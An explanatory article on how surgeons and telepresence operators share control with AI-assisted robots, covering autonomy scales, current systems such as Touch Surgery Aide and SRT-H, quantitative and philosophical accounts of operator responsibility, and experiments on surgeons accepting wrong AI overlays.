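# Human operators of AI-assisted robots: control, error detection and responsibility in surgery and telepresence

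## How a person and an AI-assisted robot divide the work

A person controls a teleoperated robot through a console or other remote controls, from across the room or from another continent. This person is called the operator, or the surgeon when the robot operates on a patient. The first surgical robot that US regulators cleared, in 1993, was a motorised camera holder (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*). Telepresence robots, a related family, let a person see, move and speak in a distant place. For most of their history, these robots have copied the operator's movements and done little else. Artificial intelligence (AI), which here mostly means software that has learned from recorded examples, can now mark what the operator should look at, suggest the next move, alter a command before it reaches the robot or carry out a step alone.

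How the operator and the robot divide the work at a given moment affects whether the operator still notices the software's mistakes. It also affects who is responsible if someone is harmed: the operator, the maker, the hospital, or several of them together.

### One gallbladder, seen from the console

In a robotic gallbladder removal, the surgeon sits at a console away from the patient and watches video from an endoscope, a thin camera that enters the belly through a small cut. She moves two hand controls, and the robot reproduces her movements at the tips of two instruments while filtering out tremor. She also presses foot pedals to steer the camera, switch instruments, or freeze the instruments while she adjusts her workspace. According to *Automating Endoscope Motion in Robotic Surgery*, using the pedals interrupts the work, lengthens operations and can overload the surgeon.

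The technique in *Expanded Comprehensive Robotic Cholecystectomy Dataset (CRCD)* (2024) has eleven main steps. The surgeon exposes the area, pulls the neck of the gallbladder aside and opens the front and back of the membrane over the small triangle where the gallbladder's duct and artery run. She frees the cystic duct, which connects the gallbladder to the main bile duct, and then the cystic artery. She clips both, then cuts them, peels the gallbladder off the liver and takes it out in a bag.

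Clipping the cystic duct takes both hands. The left instrument keeps the gallbladder under tension while the right one brings a clip applier around the duct, closes it, opens it again and withdraws. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses these movements as success criteria for robot trials: three clips go on, and the scissors close between the second and the third. An ordinary surgical robot provides only steadiness and reach, so the surgeon has to decide which tube is the cystic duct. That decision is the one to worry about, because the main bile duct runs close by and a surgeon can mistake one for the other.

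Almost everything the surgeon knows about the inside of the patient comes through the machine. Until recently, most systems provided only images. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive, the maker of the widely used da Vinci robots, announced European clearance in September 2026 for instruments that let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling forces through the controls. The console also takes her away from the bedside. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) describes how this affects her relations with the rest of the team, especially where the console encloses her head, and argues that new technology changes who holds information and who anticipates the next step.

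### Four places for the software

AI can advise the surgeon. It can colour the duct on an overlay, display a warning or draw a line showing where to cut, but the instruments move only when she moves them. A mistake in the advice can therefore affect the patient only through what she does or fails to do.

It can also limit or adjust motion. Engineers call this shared control because the robot's movement depends on both the operator's command and the machine's own. A rule called arbitration sets how much weight each gets. Most established robots for spinal surgery work roughly this way. They position or constrain a guide, and the surgeon drills or inserts the screw through it, as *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* describes. The knee-surgery tool TMINI, reviewed by Lee and colleagues, automatically compensates for movements of the surgeon's hand. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* describes robots for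 eye surgery that steady the instrument against tremor. Some of these functions use plain geometry rather than AI in the sense of learned software. Either way, the surgeon may not be able to tell which part of a movement was hers.

A third arrangement has the robot and operator take turns or split the instruments between them. *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) reports that the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), a research machine that sutures soft tissue, placed 94.74% of its stitches accurately when it worked alone and 98.1% when a person intervened in 25% of the work. Human help therefore reduced misplaced stitches by nearly two thirds. The work was shared according to the robot's estimate of its own reliability, a method called "confidence-based". This method helps with errors made when that estimate is low, but does much less for errors made when it is high, which the operator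 has to notice without a prompt.

A person and an AI system can each control different instruments. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (2025), a review of robotic assistants, describes a system that kept tissue taut while a surgeon cut it, in 25 experiments on silicone models, with no prior information about the material. In a simulated task from the same review, people controlled the grippers and AI controlled the cautery (the tool that burns tissue to cut or seal it). These mixed teams succeeded every time. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* describes software that moves the camera to keep the instruments centred in the picture and returns control to the surgeon when needed.

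Finally, under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a step by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Such robots are already used on patients. TSolution One, a robot for hip and knee replacement, mills the bone to a plan the surgeon has approved, while she watches the monitor and the cutting tool. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue with a waterjet once the surgeon has completed the treatment map. The surgeon's hands are free, and she contributes to safety only through the plan, her attention and her ability to stop the machine.

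### The scale from 0 to 5

Researchers usually describe these arrangements with a six-level scale, which *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* traces to a proposal by Yang and colleagues. The scale is based on who performs each of four functions: generating an option, selecting it, executing it and monitoring the result. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* sets out these functions, which an international technical report on medical equipment recommends for describing autonomy. Lee and colleagues turned the scale into working definitions and applied them to the 49 surgical robots they found in US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records from 2015 to December 2023.

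| Level | Who does what | FDA-cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The surgeon works without a robot | Outside the review |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon controls every movement continuously; the robot may steady, guide or constrain her hand | 42, including da Vinci |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon selects a task and supplies its parameters; the robot runs preprogrammed actions | 4, including AquaBeam and TMINI |
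| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes plans for the individual patient; the surgeon chooses or revises one; the robot executes it | 3: TSolution One, a prostate biopsy robot and a hair transplant robot |
| 4, high-level autonomy | The robot selects the plan and, once the surgeon approves it, can finish without her help | None |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot plans and operates without prior approval | None |

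Only 19 of the 49 robots came with clinical testing data, though these included all three at level 3. FDA records showed machine learning in only two systems, and makers advertised it for three more whose FDA summaries did not mention it. The count is almost three years old, so it cannot show how many such systems hospitals have now.

The level numbers also vary between papers. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, put robotic bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery, and consider the cardiac pacemaker level 5 "in all but name". Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3. Gumbs and colleagues look at whether a hand or a machine alters the tissue, while Lee and colleagues look at who chose the plan, which in bone milling is still the surgeon. The gastrointestinal review rates most commercial systems level 0, which Lee and colleagues reserve for surgery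 without a robot. Lee and colleagues' version seems more useful for questions of responsibility because it separates choosing the plan from carrying it out.

Even so, the scale has no separate category for advice, so it doesn't capture how advice affects the surgeon's judgment. A level 1 robot stays at level 1 when someone adds an overlay that points to the wrong duct, because the surgeon still commands every movement.

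### What exists in late 2026

Two systems mark out the distance between the operating room and the laboratory.

Touch Surgery Aide is a computer that analyses surgical video during the operation. Medtronic's *A new era for surgery with real-time AI* (2026) gave "an early look" at it in July, before a meeting of robotic surgeons, but included no results from patients. (The 1,500 operating rooms in the announcement use the company's wider range of video and training tools.) Its first application for robotic surgery, Instrument Exit Point, works with Medtronic's Hugo robot and marks the spot where an instrument left the camera's view. A company representative told MedTech Dive that the problem is like a car's blind spot. It is a hazard because an instrument that can burn or cut may be touching something the surgeon cannot see.

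According to the clearance documents that the FDA (2026) issued on 4 June, the software processes about ten frames a second and recognises three instruments, two kinds of forceps and a pair of curved shears. When one of them leaves the picture, the software marks its last visible position on the Aide's own monitor, which supplements the Hugo displays. It does not control anything or estimate where the instrument has gone. The cleared version, which surgeons can get now, uses a locked algorithm that does not change with use, and Medtronic submitted no plan for changing it after clearance. The company describes the platform as designed to "continuously learn and evolve", and later applications may do so.

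Medtronic's subsidiary Covidien tested the software on recorded operations and in mock operating rooms. It measured how often and how promptly the software detected exits, and reported that the results met preset criteria, but the public summary includes neither the criteria nor the numbers. Covidien also reported that surgeons could interpret the display and that the mental load was appropriate. This is some evidence that the mark is readable, but it doesn't show how often surgeons would notice an exit that the software had missed.

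SRT-H, a robot from Johns Hopkins University and its partners, is at the other extreme. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *SRT-H* that it succeeded without human intervention on eight out of eight pig gallbladders, all outside the body and none of which it had encountered before. According to the team's project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the robot did the clipping and cutting, not the whole removal. The university's announcement, as carried by The Robot Report, put the number of tasks at 17.

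The system has two layers, both trained to imitate people. Every three seconds, the upper layer uses the latest camera images to issue an instruction in words, either the next task ("place second clip on left tube") or a correction, such as moving the right gripper away. The lower layer turns the words and images into about two seconds of motion. For training, the team recorded some 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 pig gallbladders. In some, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as by missing a grasp, and then showed it how to recover. This training helped in the trials. In one recording, the clip applier heads for both tubes at once, and the upper layer redirects it to one.

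*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a news summary of the research, reports that the robot paused for people to load clips and change tools, which a nurse normally does, and that it was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon in a preliminary comparison. The number of trials was also small. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still succeed on eight in a row about 6% of the time. The tissues also did not bleed or move with breathing, as they would in a living patient. Nordqvist notes that the more advanced demonstrations of autonomous soft-tissue surgery are still limited to animals and to tissue outside the body.

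SRT-H corrected its own mistakes, so its eight successes don't show whether a supervising surgeon would have caught any that it failed to correct.

### Telepresence robots

A typical telepresence robot is a wheeled base with a camera, a microphone and a screen that shows the operator's face. Some models have arms. A doctor can use one to visit a ward, or an employee can use one to visit an office. Like the surgeon, the operator knows the place only through the robot's sensors, works with latency (the delay between her movement and seeing the robot respond), and may have software steer or brake for her.

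The two kinds of robot work in quite different surroundings, though. A surgical robot works on one anaesthetised patient, with a trained team at the table who can take over. A telepresence robot moves among people who may never have agreed to its presence, often with no colleague beside it, and its operator may have had only a few minutes of instruction. Its likely harms are collisions, falls and breaches of privacy rather than surgical injuries such as a cut duct.

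Surgeons at the University of California San Diego used teleoperated humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from large live animals, according to New Atlas' *Teleoperated humanoid robots complete first-ever live surgery*. Each robot weighs about 27 kg, compared with roughly 800 kg for a conventional surgical system. The robots needed recalibration partway through, and the operations took longer than usual. Surgeons have also operated remotely on human patients, using conventional robotic arms.

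### Three kinds of responsibility, two kinds of error

"Responsibility" can mean three things. Causal responsibility is the part a person's choices played in producing an outcome. Moral responsibility concerns whether that person deserves blame or praise, which depends on what she knew and could have done. Legal responsibility concerns the duties the law imposes, and after an injury it mostly means liability, the duty to compensate for harm.

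Suppose a surgeon starts a robot that places clips by itself, and watches it attentively. One clip has a manufacturing flaw that no ordinary inspection would reveal. It opens overnight, and bile leaks into the patient's abdomen. The surgeon's decision to start the robot is one cause of the leak, but she deserves no blame. The clip's maker may have to pay compensation even if it was not careless, because many legal systems hold producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. If the clip had held but the surgeon had spent the whole step reading messages, she would deserve blame for not watching, even though she would have caused no harm and would owe no compensation.

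Official descriptions of surgical robots tend not to separate control, error detection and responsibility. The FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because every cleared system requires the surgeon's direct and continuous control, and by that definition the surgeon is entirely responsible for safety. Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be adequate for more autonomous machines. The clearance summary for Instrument Exit Point likewise makes users "fully responsible for clinical decisions". Such a statement assigns a duty but cannot establish what caused an injury or whether the surgeon had a fair chance to prevent it.

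The surgeon's chance of preventing it depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem the machine did not flag. Researchers call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. Instrument Exit Point could lead to either. If the mark appears at the left edge of the screen, and the surgeon searches there although she saw the shears leave on the right, she commits an error of commission. If she has come to wait for the mark, and an instrument outside the three supported types drifts out of view, no mark appears and she may not notice that the instrument has gone. Covidien limited how long the mark stays on screen to reduce over-reliance. That may discourage surgeons from trusting an old mark, but it can hardly help when no mark has appeared.

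## Theories of how much the operator answers for

A surgeon who follows a software overlay and cuts the wrong duct has made the cut herself, but the software influenced where she made it. Engineers have tried to calculate how much of such an action is hers. Philosophers and social scientists have asked when it is fair to blame someone who had only partial control. Because most of this work is based on definitions and well-known accidents, it can't measure how often surgeons miss a machine's mistakes, but it can show which facts matter when judging them, above all whether the operator had independent information and enough time to use it.

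### A number for the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from prediction. If an observer knows everything the machine did and still can't tell what the outcome will be, the remaining uncertainty must come from the person. Their formula compares that remainder with the total:

Operator's share = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

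Z is the final action. Y is everything the machine contributed to it: what its sensors picked up, how it analysed the data and which action it selected. H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action before the observer knows Y, and H(Z | Y) is the average uncertainty left once the observer knows it. The share is 0 when the machine's output fully determines the action and 1 when the two are unrelated.

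Suppose an overlay advises "cut" in half of all cases and "do not cut" in the other half, and a surgeon follows it 90% of the time, whichever it says. She then cuts in half of all cases, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the advice is known, she does one thing with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.1. That leaves 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits, and her share is 0.47. Other rates of following give these shares:

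| How often she follows the advice | Her share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 99% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 0 |

A surgeon who overrules the software once in ten cases therefore has nearly half of the causal responsibility, on this measure, and one who overrules it once in a hundred has about a twelfth. These are averages over many decisions, so a share of 0.47 doesn't mean that the first surgeon deserves 47% of the blame for a particular injury.

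Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon that identifies targets while a person decides whether to fire. To get numbers without observing anyone, they assume a rational operator who knows how accurate the machine is and chooses whatever has the best expected result. They measure accuracy by sensitivity, the number of standard deviations between the average reading for a target and the average reading for a harmless object. When the machine's sensitivity is more than double the operator's, her share of the responsibility falls below 20%, and when it is more than triple, her share is close to zero. If the two are equally accurate, her share is 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind.

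The operator's share of responsibility also rises if she and the machine's designers weigh mistakes differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is below 10% if both use similar thresholds for raising an alarm, but 40–50% if the thresholds differ more than tenfold. By the same reasoning, a surgical warning system that goes off at the slightest doubt would leave the surgeon with more to decide than one with a threshold closer to the surgeon's own.

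The general formula applies even when the operator is irrational or poorly informed, but the relation between advice and action must stay stable long enough to be measured. Surgeons learn, get tired and become used to an overlay, so a share of responsibility calculated in the first month may be wrong by the sixth. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it settles.

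In the weapon example, the operator and the machine are assumed to observe different, uncorrelated features of the target, such as its appearance and its radar signature. This assumption fits surgery badly because an overlay on the endoscope picture uses the same video the surgeon sees. If smoke or blood obscures the duct, both may go wrong together, and the surgeon has less independent information than the operator in the model.

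### What counts as a contribution

A surgeon who ignores the overlay and flips a coin scores 1, because knowing the advice removes no uncertainty about her action. The formula therefore counts noise as contribution. In a sense she (or her coin) did decide what happened, but nobody would want a surgeon to raise her share that way. A surgeon who always does the opposite of the advice scores 0, because the advice predicts her action perfectly.

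The formula also has no term for whether the action was correct. Two surgeons who each follow the software 99% of the time both score 0.08, even if one overrules it only when it is about to clip the main bile duct and the other overrules it at random. The first has prevented serious injuries, while the second has probably caused some.

The measure can also give a low share to a surgeon who works independently of the software. She might identify the duct without looking at the overlay and still match the software's answer 99% of the time because both are good at the task. Her share is again 0.08, because Douer and Meyer measure the operator's *unique* contribution, which is what she adds beyond the machine. But if both choose the wrong tube, she chose it on her own evidence, so the low share does little to excuse her.

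The formula also leaves out the maker and the hospital. It divides causal responsibility between the operator and the machine, and the effects of the maker's choice of training data count towards the machine's share. A low share for the surgeon therefore doesn't show whether the maker, the hospital or nobody should answer for the rest. The measure seems most useful in design. If surgeons' actions almost never differ from the software's, a hospital shouldn't count on the surgeons as a safeguard until it knows why.

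### Students who overruled a better machine

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the model's predictions with what people did and felt. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played factory inspectors. In each trial, a student judged whether a rectangle was an intact or a defective item. Forty percent of the items were defective, and these were longer on average, but the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped. A red or green square showed how a classification system had labeled the item. Students earned one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

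The experimenters varied the overlap between the lengths so that half the students were good judges, with a sensitivity of 2.3, and half were poor ones, with a sensitivity of 1. Every student worked with two systems, an accurate one with a sensitivity of 2.3, which classified 87% of items correctly, and a poor one with a sensitivity of 1, which classified 69% correctly. Students did 100 trials with each system, and the first 50 were for practice.

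The measured share comes from applying the same formula to the students' actual choices. Felt responsibility is the average of their answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about how much they had relied on the system rather than on themselves.

| Student and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor judge, poor system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
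| Poor judge, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good judge, poor system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good judge, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was far off for poor judges with an accurate system. They should have followed the system almost always, but they overestimated themselves and kept overruling it. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, below the 2.3 of the system alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangle and follow the light. Overruling the system raised the students' share from 12% to 46% but made the results worse, which is a milder version of the coin problem in real data.

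In a second experiment, 30 other students, all poor judges, used two accurate systems. One was set to weigh mistakes as the students should have. The other caught almost every defective item but also flagged 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted a share of 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. Felt responsibility was 2.3 with the first system and 4.2 with the second. In both experiments, predicted and measured shares differed widely when poor judges used an accurate, well-matched system.

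Across the six group averages, predicted and measured shares had a correlation of 0.98. This figure overstates the model's accuracy, because there are only six points, one condition appears twice, and the correlation can be high even when the model predicts a share of 12% and the measured share is 46%. The model ranked the arrangements well, but its predictions of the share itself were least reliable for a weak human working with a strong machine, the case that worries people most.

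The students' sense of responsibility closely followed their measured share. But statistical analysis linked it more strongly to how good they thought the system was than to their actual contribution. If surgeons are similar, software with a reputation for accuracy could make them feel less responsible even if they overrule it as often as before.

The participants were mostly engineering students, and each rectangle stayed on the screen for 30 seconds. They learned after every trial whether they had been right, while surgeons often find out much later, if at all. The students also erred by trusting the system too little, which is the opposite of automation bias, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often surgeons accept wrong advice.

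### Judging one decision afterwards

The original formula uses entropy, which is calculated from a distribution of decisions, but an investigator examining an injury has only one decision. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) apply the original formula to logged decisions for repeated use and add two measures for a single event.

One theory measures the operator's share of the information. It uses three probability estimates: what she should have believed from the machine alone, from her own observation alone, and from both. Her share is the distance from the combined estimate to the machine's, divided by the sum of the combined estimate's distances to the machine's and to her own. The nearer the combined estimate is to her own, the larger her share. Distance here means the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical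 distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

The other measures how reasonable her choice was. It subtracts the expected value of the best option from that of her choice, then raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the difference. The best option scores 1, and clearly worse ones score close to 0.

In a surgical version of their abstract worked example, software warns that the tube in the clip applier is the main bile duct. The probability that this is the duct is 72% based on the warning alone, 1% based on the surgeon's own view of the anatomy, and 8% based on both. The distances are 0.58 and 0.16, so she contributes 79% of the information. A correct decision earns 10 points, a needless stop loses 10 and a missed danger loses 20. Ignoring the warning then has an expected value of 7.6, against −8.4 for obeying it, so ignoring it scores the maximum of 1 for reasonableness. In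 this example the warning turns out to be right, so her reasonable choice to ignore it has a bad outcome, as it would in 8% of such cases.

The separation is valuable because an investigator who saw only the ignored warning might well have blamed her. However, the verdict depends heavily on the points. An injured bile duct is surely much more than twice as bad as a needless pause. If the injury carries a penalty of 500 points instead of 20, ignoring the warning has an expected value of −30.8, and on the same evidence the surgeon acted unreasonably. The units also matter. Dividing all the original points by ten leaves the decision unchanged but raises the score for obeying the warning from practically 0 to 0.20. A court would need a principled way to set the scale before it could use such a number.

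The calculation also assumes that the surgeon knows the software's error rates, and makers don't always publish them.

Knowing them doesn't necessarily protect an operator from blame. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, applied the original model to a cheese factory in Israel. When one of 30 milk containers runs empty, a sensor alerts the control room and the operator starts the cleaning. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full container as empty. The cleaning fluid then ruins the milk, which costs 5,040 shekels on average. If the operator goes to check and the container really is empty, the delay costs 750 shekels.

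The operators estimated that they could tell the state of a container from memory 90% of the time. But after an alert, a container that the operator believed was full still had about a 99.8% probability of being empty. Obeying such an alert has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while checking it costs nearly 750, so a rational operator always obeys and his share of the responsibility is zero.

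The researchers then described three incidents to five people at the factory. In the first, the operator obeyed a false alert and 2,000 litres of milk were wasted. The respondent who was a control-room operator thought the operator in the incident bore little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker held him responsible. In another incident, an operator checked an alert and found that it was correct. Most of the five thought he had acted properly, but three still held him responsible for the delay.

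The supervisor was right that a call to the absent shift manager would have saved the milk, since in the story the manager had filled the container half an hour earlier. But the factory has roughly 3,900 alerts a month for each false one, and nothing had made the operator suspicious of this alert. It is hard to see why he should have called about it rather than any other.

Five respondents are too few to show a general pattern, and Douer and colleagues call the answers anecdotal. They also see a tendency for people to hold others more responsible than themselves, and cite the student experiments in support. But the report on those experiments put students' ratings of themselves and of others on a common scale and concluded that the students judged both similarly.

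### A veto without time or evidence

The moral arguments are easiest to compare using two cases in which a surgeon supervises a clip-placing robot and can stop it. In the *fast clip*, the robot turns toward the wrong tube and clips it within a second, before she can react. In the *hidden duct*, she has as much time as she wants, but inflamed tissue obscures the anatomy and only the software's overlay distinguishes the cystic duct from the main bile duct.

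In the hidden duct case, the ResQu model gives the surgeon a share of 0, because a rational surgeon with no information of her own to add follows a reliable overlay every time. The fast clip is harder to assess because the model leaves out time. Douer and Meyer show that an operator can have the same share with a machine that waits for approval as with one that goes ahead unless someone stops it. With real time limits, the shares differ. On the assumptions of the first table, a surgeon who tries to overrule the robot in 10% of cases, but succeeds in only half of them, has a share of 0.29 instead of 0.47. To detect this difference, an investigator would have to record both what the robot did and what the surgeon tried to make it do.

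The best-known claim about such situations is that nobody may be responsible. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), starts from the principle that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. The operator answers for the use of a machine that works as its manual describes, because the operator can predict what it will do, and the manufacturer answers for flaws. But neither can predict a machine that changes its own rules during use, because its behavior depends partly on experience it gained after leaving the factory. Nobody then has enough control to be justly held responsible, and Matthias doesn't think society can realistically give up such machines.

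One of Matthias's examples is very close to telepresence. A technician on Earth drives a vehicle on Mars by remote control, and signals take 20 minutes to travel. The vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Matthias concludes that neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible. This vehicle doesn't learn, so poor visibility and latency alone are enough to remove the technician's control.

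The surgeon in the fast clip example is in much the same position during that second. But lack of control at the last moment excuses a person less if they had control earlier, and the driving example doesn't address whether someone should have been driving in a sandstorm. The surgeon chose to start the robot, and if she knew that it could close a clip faster than she could react, it is fair to ask why she let it near the bile duct.

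Matthias also considers having a human expert check the work of software that diagnoses lung cancer and take responsibility for it. He rejects this because the software is meant for places where no expert is available. In an operating room, the surgeon at the console is an expert. Her checking largely closes the responsibility gap when she can see the duct herself, but it does little when the duct is hidden, because she would be checking the software against its own overlay.

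The gap is also narrower for software with a locked algorithm, such as Instrument Exit Point. Its maker can't foresee every mistake, but can measure how often they happen and publish the result. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might answer for selling a machine without properly advertising its dangers. Someone also decided that the error rate was acceptable, even if nobody could have prevented a particular error.

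Madeleine Elish, then at the Data & Society research institute, worries that blame will fall on whoever is closest rather than on nobody. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who serves as a moral crumple zone protects the technological system by taking the blame, despite having had limited control over it.

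Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Yet the plant's managers had known for weeks about the problem that led to the clogged pipe and chosen to keep the reactor running.

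A surgeon at a console likewise depends on what the machine shows her. Elish describes the same arrangement in modern airliners, where the pilot's controls send commands to a computer, which moves the aircraft. After the fast clip, saying "the surgeon failed to stop the robot" would be true but misleading, much like that headline. In the case of the hidden duct, saying the surgeon "approved" the clip could mislead in the same way.

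To call an operator a moral crumple zone, one first has to know how much control they had, because the term implies that the blame is misplaced. Elish works this out by reconstructing the control room and the decisions around it. This is slower than applying a formula, but it can account for the managers and designers whom the ResQu model leaves out. She doesn't excuse the operators, and accepts that their actions made the accident worse. The term doesn't apply to a surgeon who had a clear view and plenty of time but wasn't watching. Because Elish chose famous accidents, her cases can show that operators are sometimes blamed this way, but not how often.

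In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for control. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing requires that the outcome always be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. They extend this account to civilian machines such as self-driving cars, although the debate began with autonomous weapons.

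The fast clip fails on tracking because the robot's action was not affected by the surgeon's reason to spare the main bile duct or by the duct being in front of it. A bigger stop button wouldn't help, but making the robot pause whenever it is unsure which tube it is approaching might, provided its uncertainty is a good guide to its errors.

The case of the hidden duct is less clear. If the overlay reliably distinguishes the tubes, the system may satisfy tracking even though the surgeon contributes nothing at that moment. Douer and Meyer would not call her involvement meaningful, because they think meaningful control requires some causal responsibility for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven allow that the designers could have control. Their view seems better here, because it matters more to the patient that the system reliably does what people have good reason to want than that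 the surgeon personally changed the result.

Tracing is the weaker condition in practice. Its requirement of "at least one human" is easy to satisfy on paper, because a hospital can name the surgeon. The requirement is meaningful only if that person could understand what the system might do and influence it. Tracing also doesn't show how to divide responsibility when it leads to several people, such as the engineer who chose the training images, the manager who bought the robot and the surgeon who switched it on.

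HOT-BOT, a framework for surgical robots, avoids that difficulty by keeping ultimate accountability with the surgeon. There is a good case for this, because the patient knows whom to ask and the surgeon can't dismiss a bad result as the robot's doing. It works if accountability means that she must explain why she used the robot, how she supervised it and what happened. She can do all of this after the fast clip. But it goes wrong if people take "ultimate accountability" to mean that the injury was her fault. Douer and Meyer describe a double bind in which an operator has a duty but lacks the authority to carry it out. A surgeon with a one-second veto is no better off, because she doesn't have time to use the authority she has. Hospital rules that assign her blame as well as accountability make her a moral crumple zone.

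The legal scholar Frank Pasquale focuses instead on the machine's role, distinguishing machines that replace a professional from those that assist one. The distinction makes sense when the roles are clear. If software decides without a professional, attention naturally shifts to the people who built and deployed it. A professional's judgment remains open to criticism when the software assists her and she can form her own view.

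The hidden duct case involves both assistance and replacement. The overlay officially assists the surgeon, who can refuse to clip, but it has replaced her in identifying the duct. In the fast clip case, a surgeon is present, but the robot has replaced her for the critical second. Pasquale's distinction would be more accurate if applied to each step of an operation rather than to the whole machine. A low ResQu share could mean that the software has taken over a step, or that the surgeon and the software agree because both are right. A hospital could tell the difference by asking surgeons to identify the duct before the overlay appears and comparing their answers with what they do once it is on.

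## Experiments on whether surgeons catch wrong AI advice

Researchers can make a similar comparison in the laboratory where, unlike in the hospital, they know which advice is wrong because they chose it. They can count how often surgeons follow wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. However, much of the evidence still comes from doctors who read scans, which doesn't involve cutting tissue or dealing with bleeding.

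### Nineteen surgeons and 71 wrong overlays

Morais, Filicori and colleagues showed 19 surgeons a total of 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups rather than the output of real software. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a newsletter summary of their paper in *Surgical Endoscopy*, the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%) and 76.9% of the correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 65.4%.

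Together, these percentages reveal how many correct overlays there were. The only number that fits is 160, which gives the following counts:

| Overlay | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 43 | 28 | 71 |
| Correct | 123 | 37 | 160 |

About 31% of the overlays were therefore wrong. The surgeons rejected 65 overlays, of which 28 were wrong and 37 were correct. A surgeon who approved every overlay without looking would have been right 69.3% of the time, slightly more often than these surgeons were. That comparison is a little unfair to them because it treats a needless rejection and a wrong cut as equally bad. Their rejections did more good than harm if a wrong cut is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a needless rejection, which it surely is in gallbladder surgery.

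It is harder to tell how much of this was automation bias. STITCHES describes the experiment as controlled and two-phase, but doesn't explain the phases, give results for surgeons working without overlays or break the figures down by experience. The 19 surgeons made 231 judgments, but would have made 380 if each had judged an overlay on all 20 frames. Perhaps some frames had no overlay, or the percentages come from only one phase.

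The missing comparison matters because some surgeons would have chosen a bad line unaided. If they would have approved the same wrong lines 40% of the time without AI, the overlay would account for about 21 percentage points of the 60.6%, and the rest would be ordinary surgical error. If they would almost never have approved those lines, nearly all of the 60.6% would be automation bias. In either case, 60.6% is the rate at which surgeons approved wrong advice in this setting, which a hospital needs to know if it relies on them as a safeguard.

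### Telling right from wrong

Surgeons can accept wrong advice because they are too willing to accept any advice, or because they can't tell good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates the two. Its measure of the ability to discriminate is sensitivity, or d′, the same measure that Douer and Meyer used for their weapon operators and student inspectors:

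d′ = z(correct advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. For the surgeons, z(0.769) is 0.74 and z(0.606) is 0.27, so their sensitivity, d′, is about 0.47. Someone who accepted right and wrong overlays equally often would score 0. A surgeon with this sensitivity who saw a right and a wrong overlay side by side would pick the right one about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The students whom Douer and Meyer deliberately made poor judges of rectangles had a sensitivity of 1.

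The surgeons also tended to accept the overlays. If they lost that bias but were no better at telling correct overlays from wrong ones, they would accept a calculated 59% of correct overlays and 41% of wrong ones. Their difficulty in telling them apart seems to me more worrying than the bias, but some of it may come from having to judge from the frames without touching the tissue.

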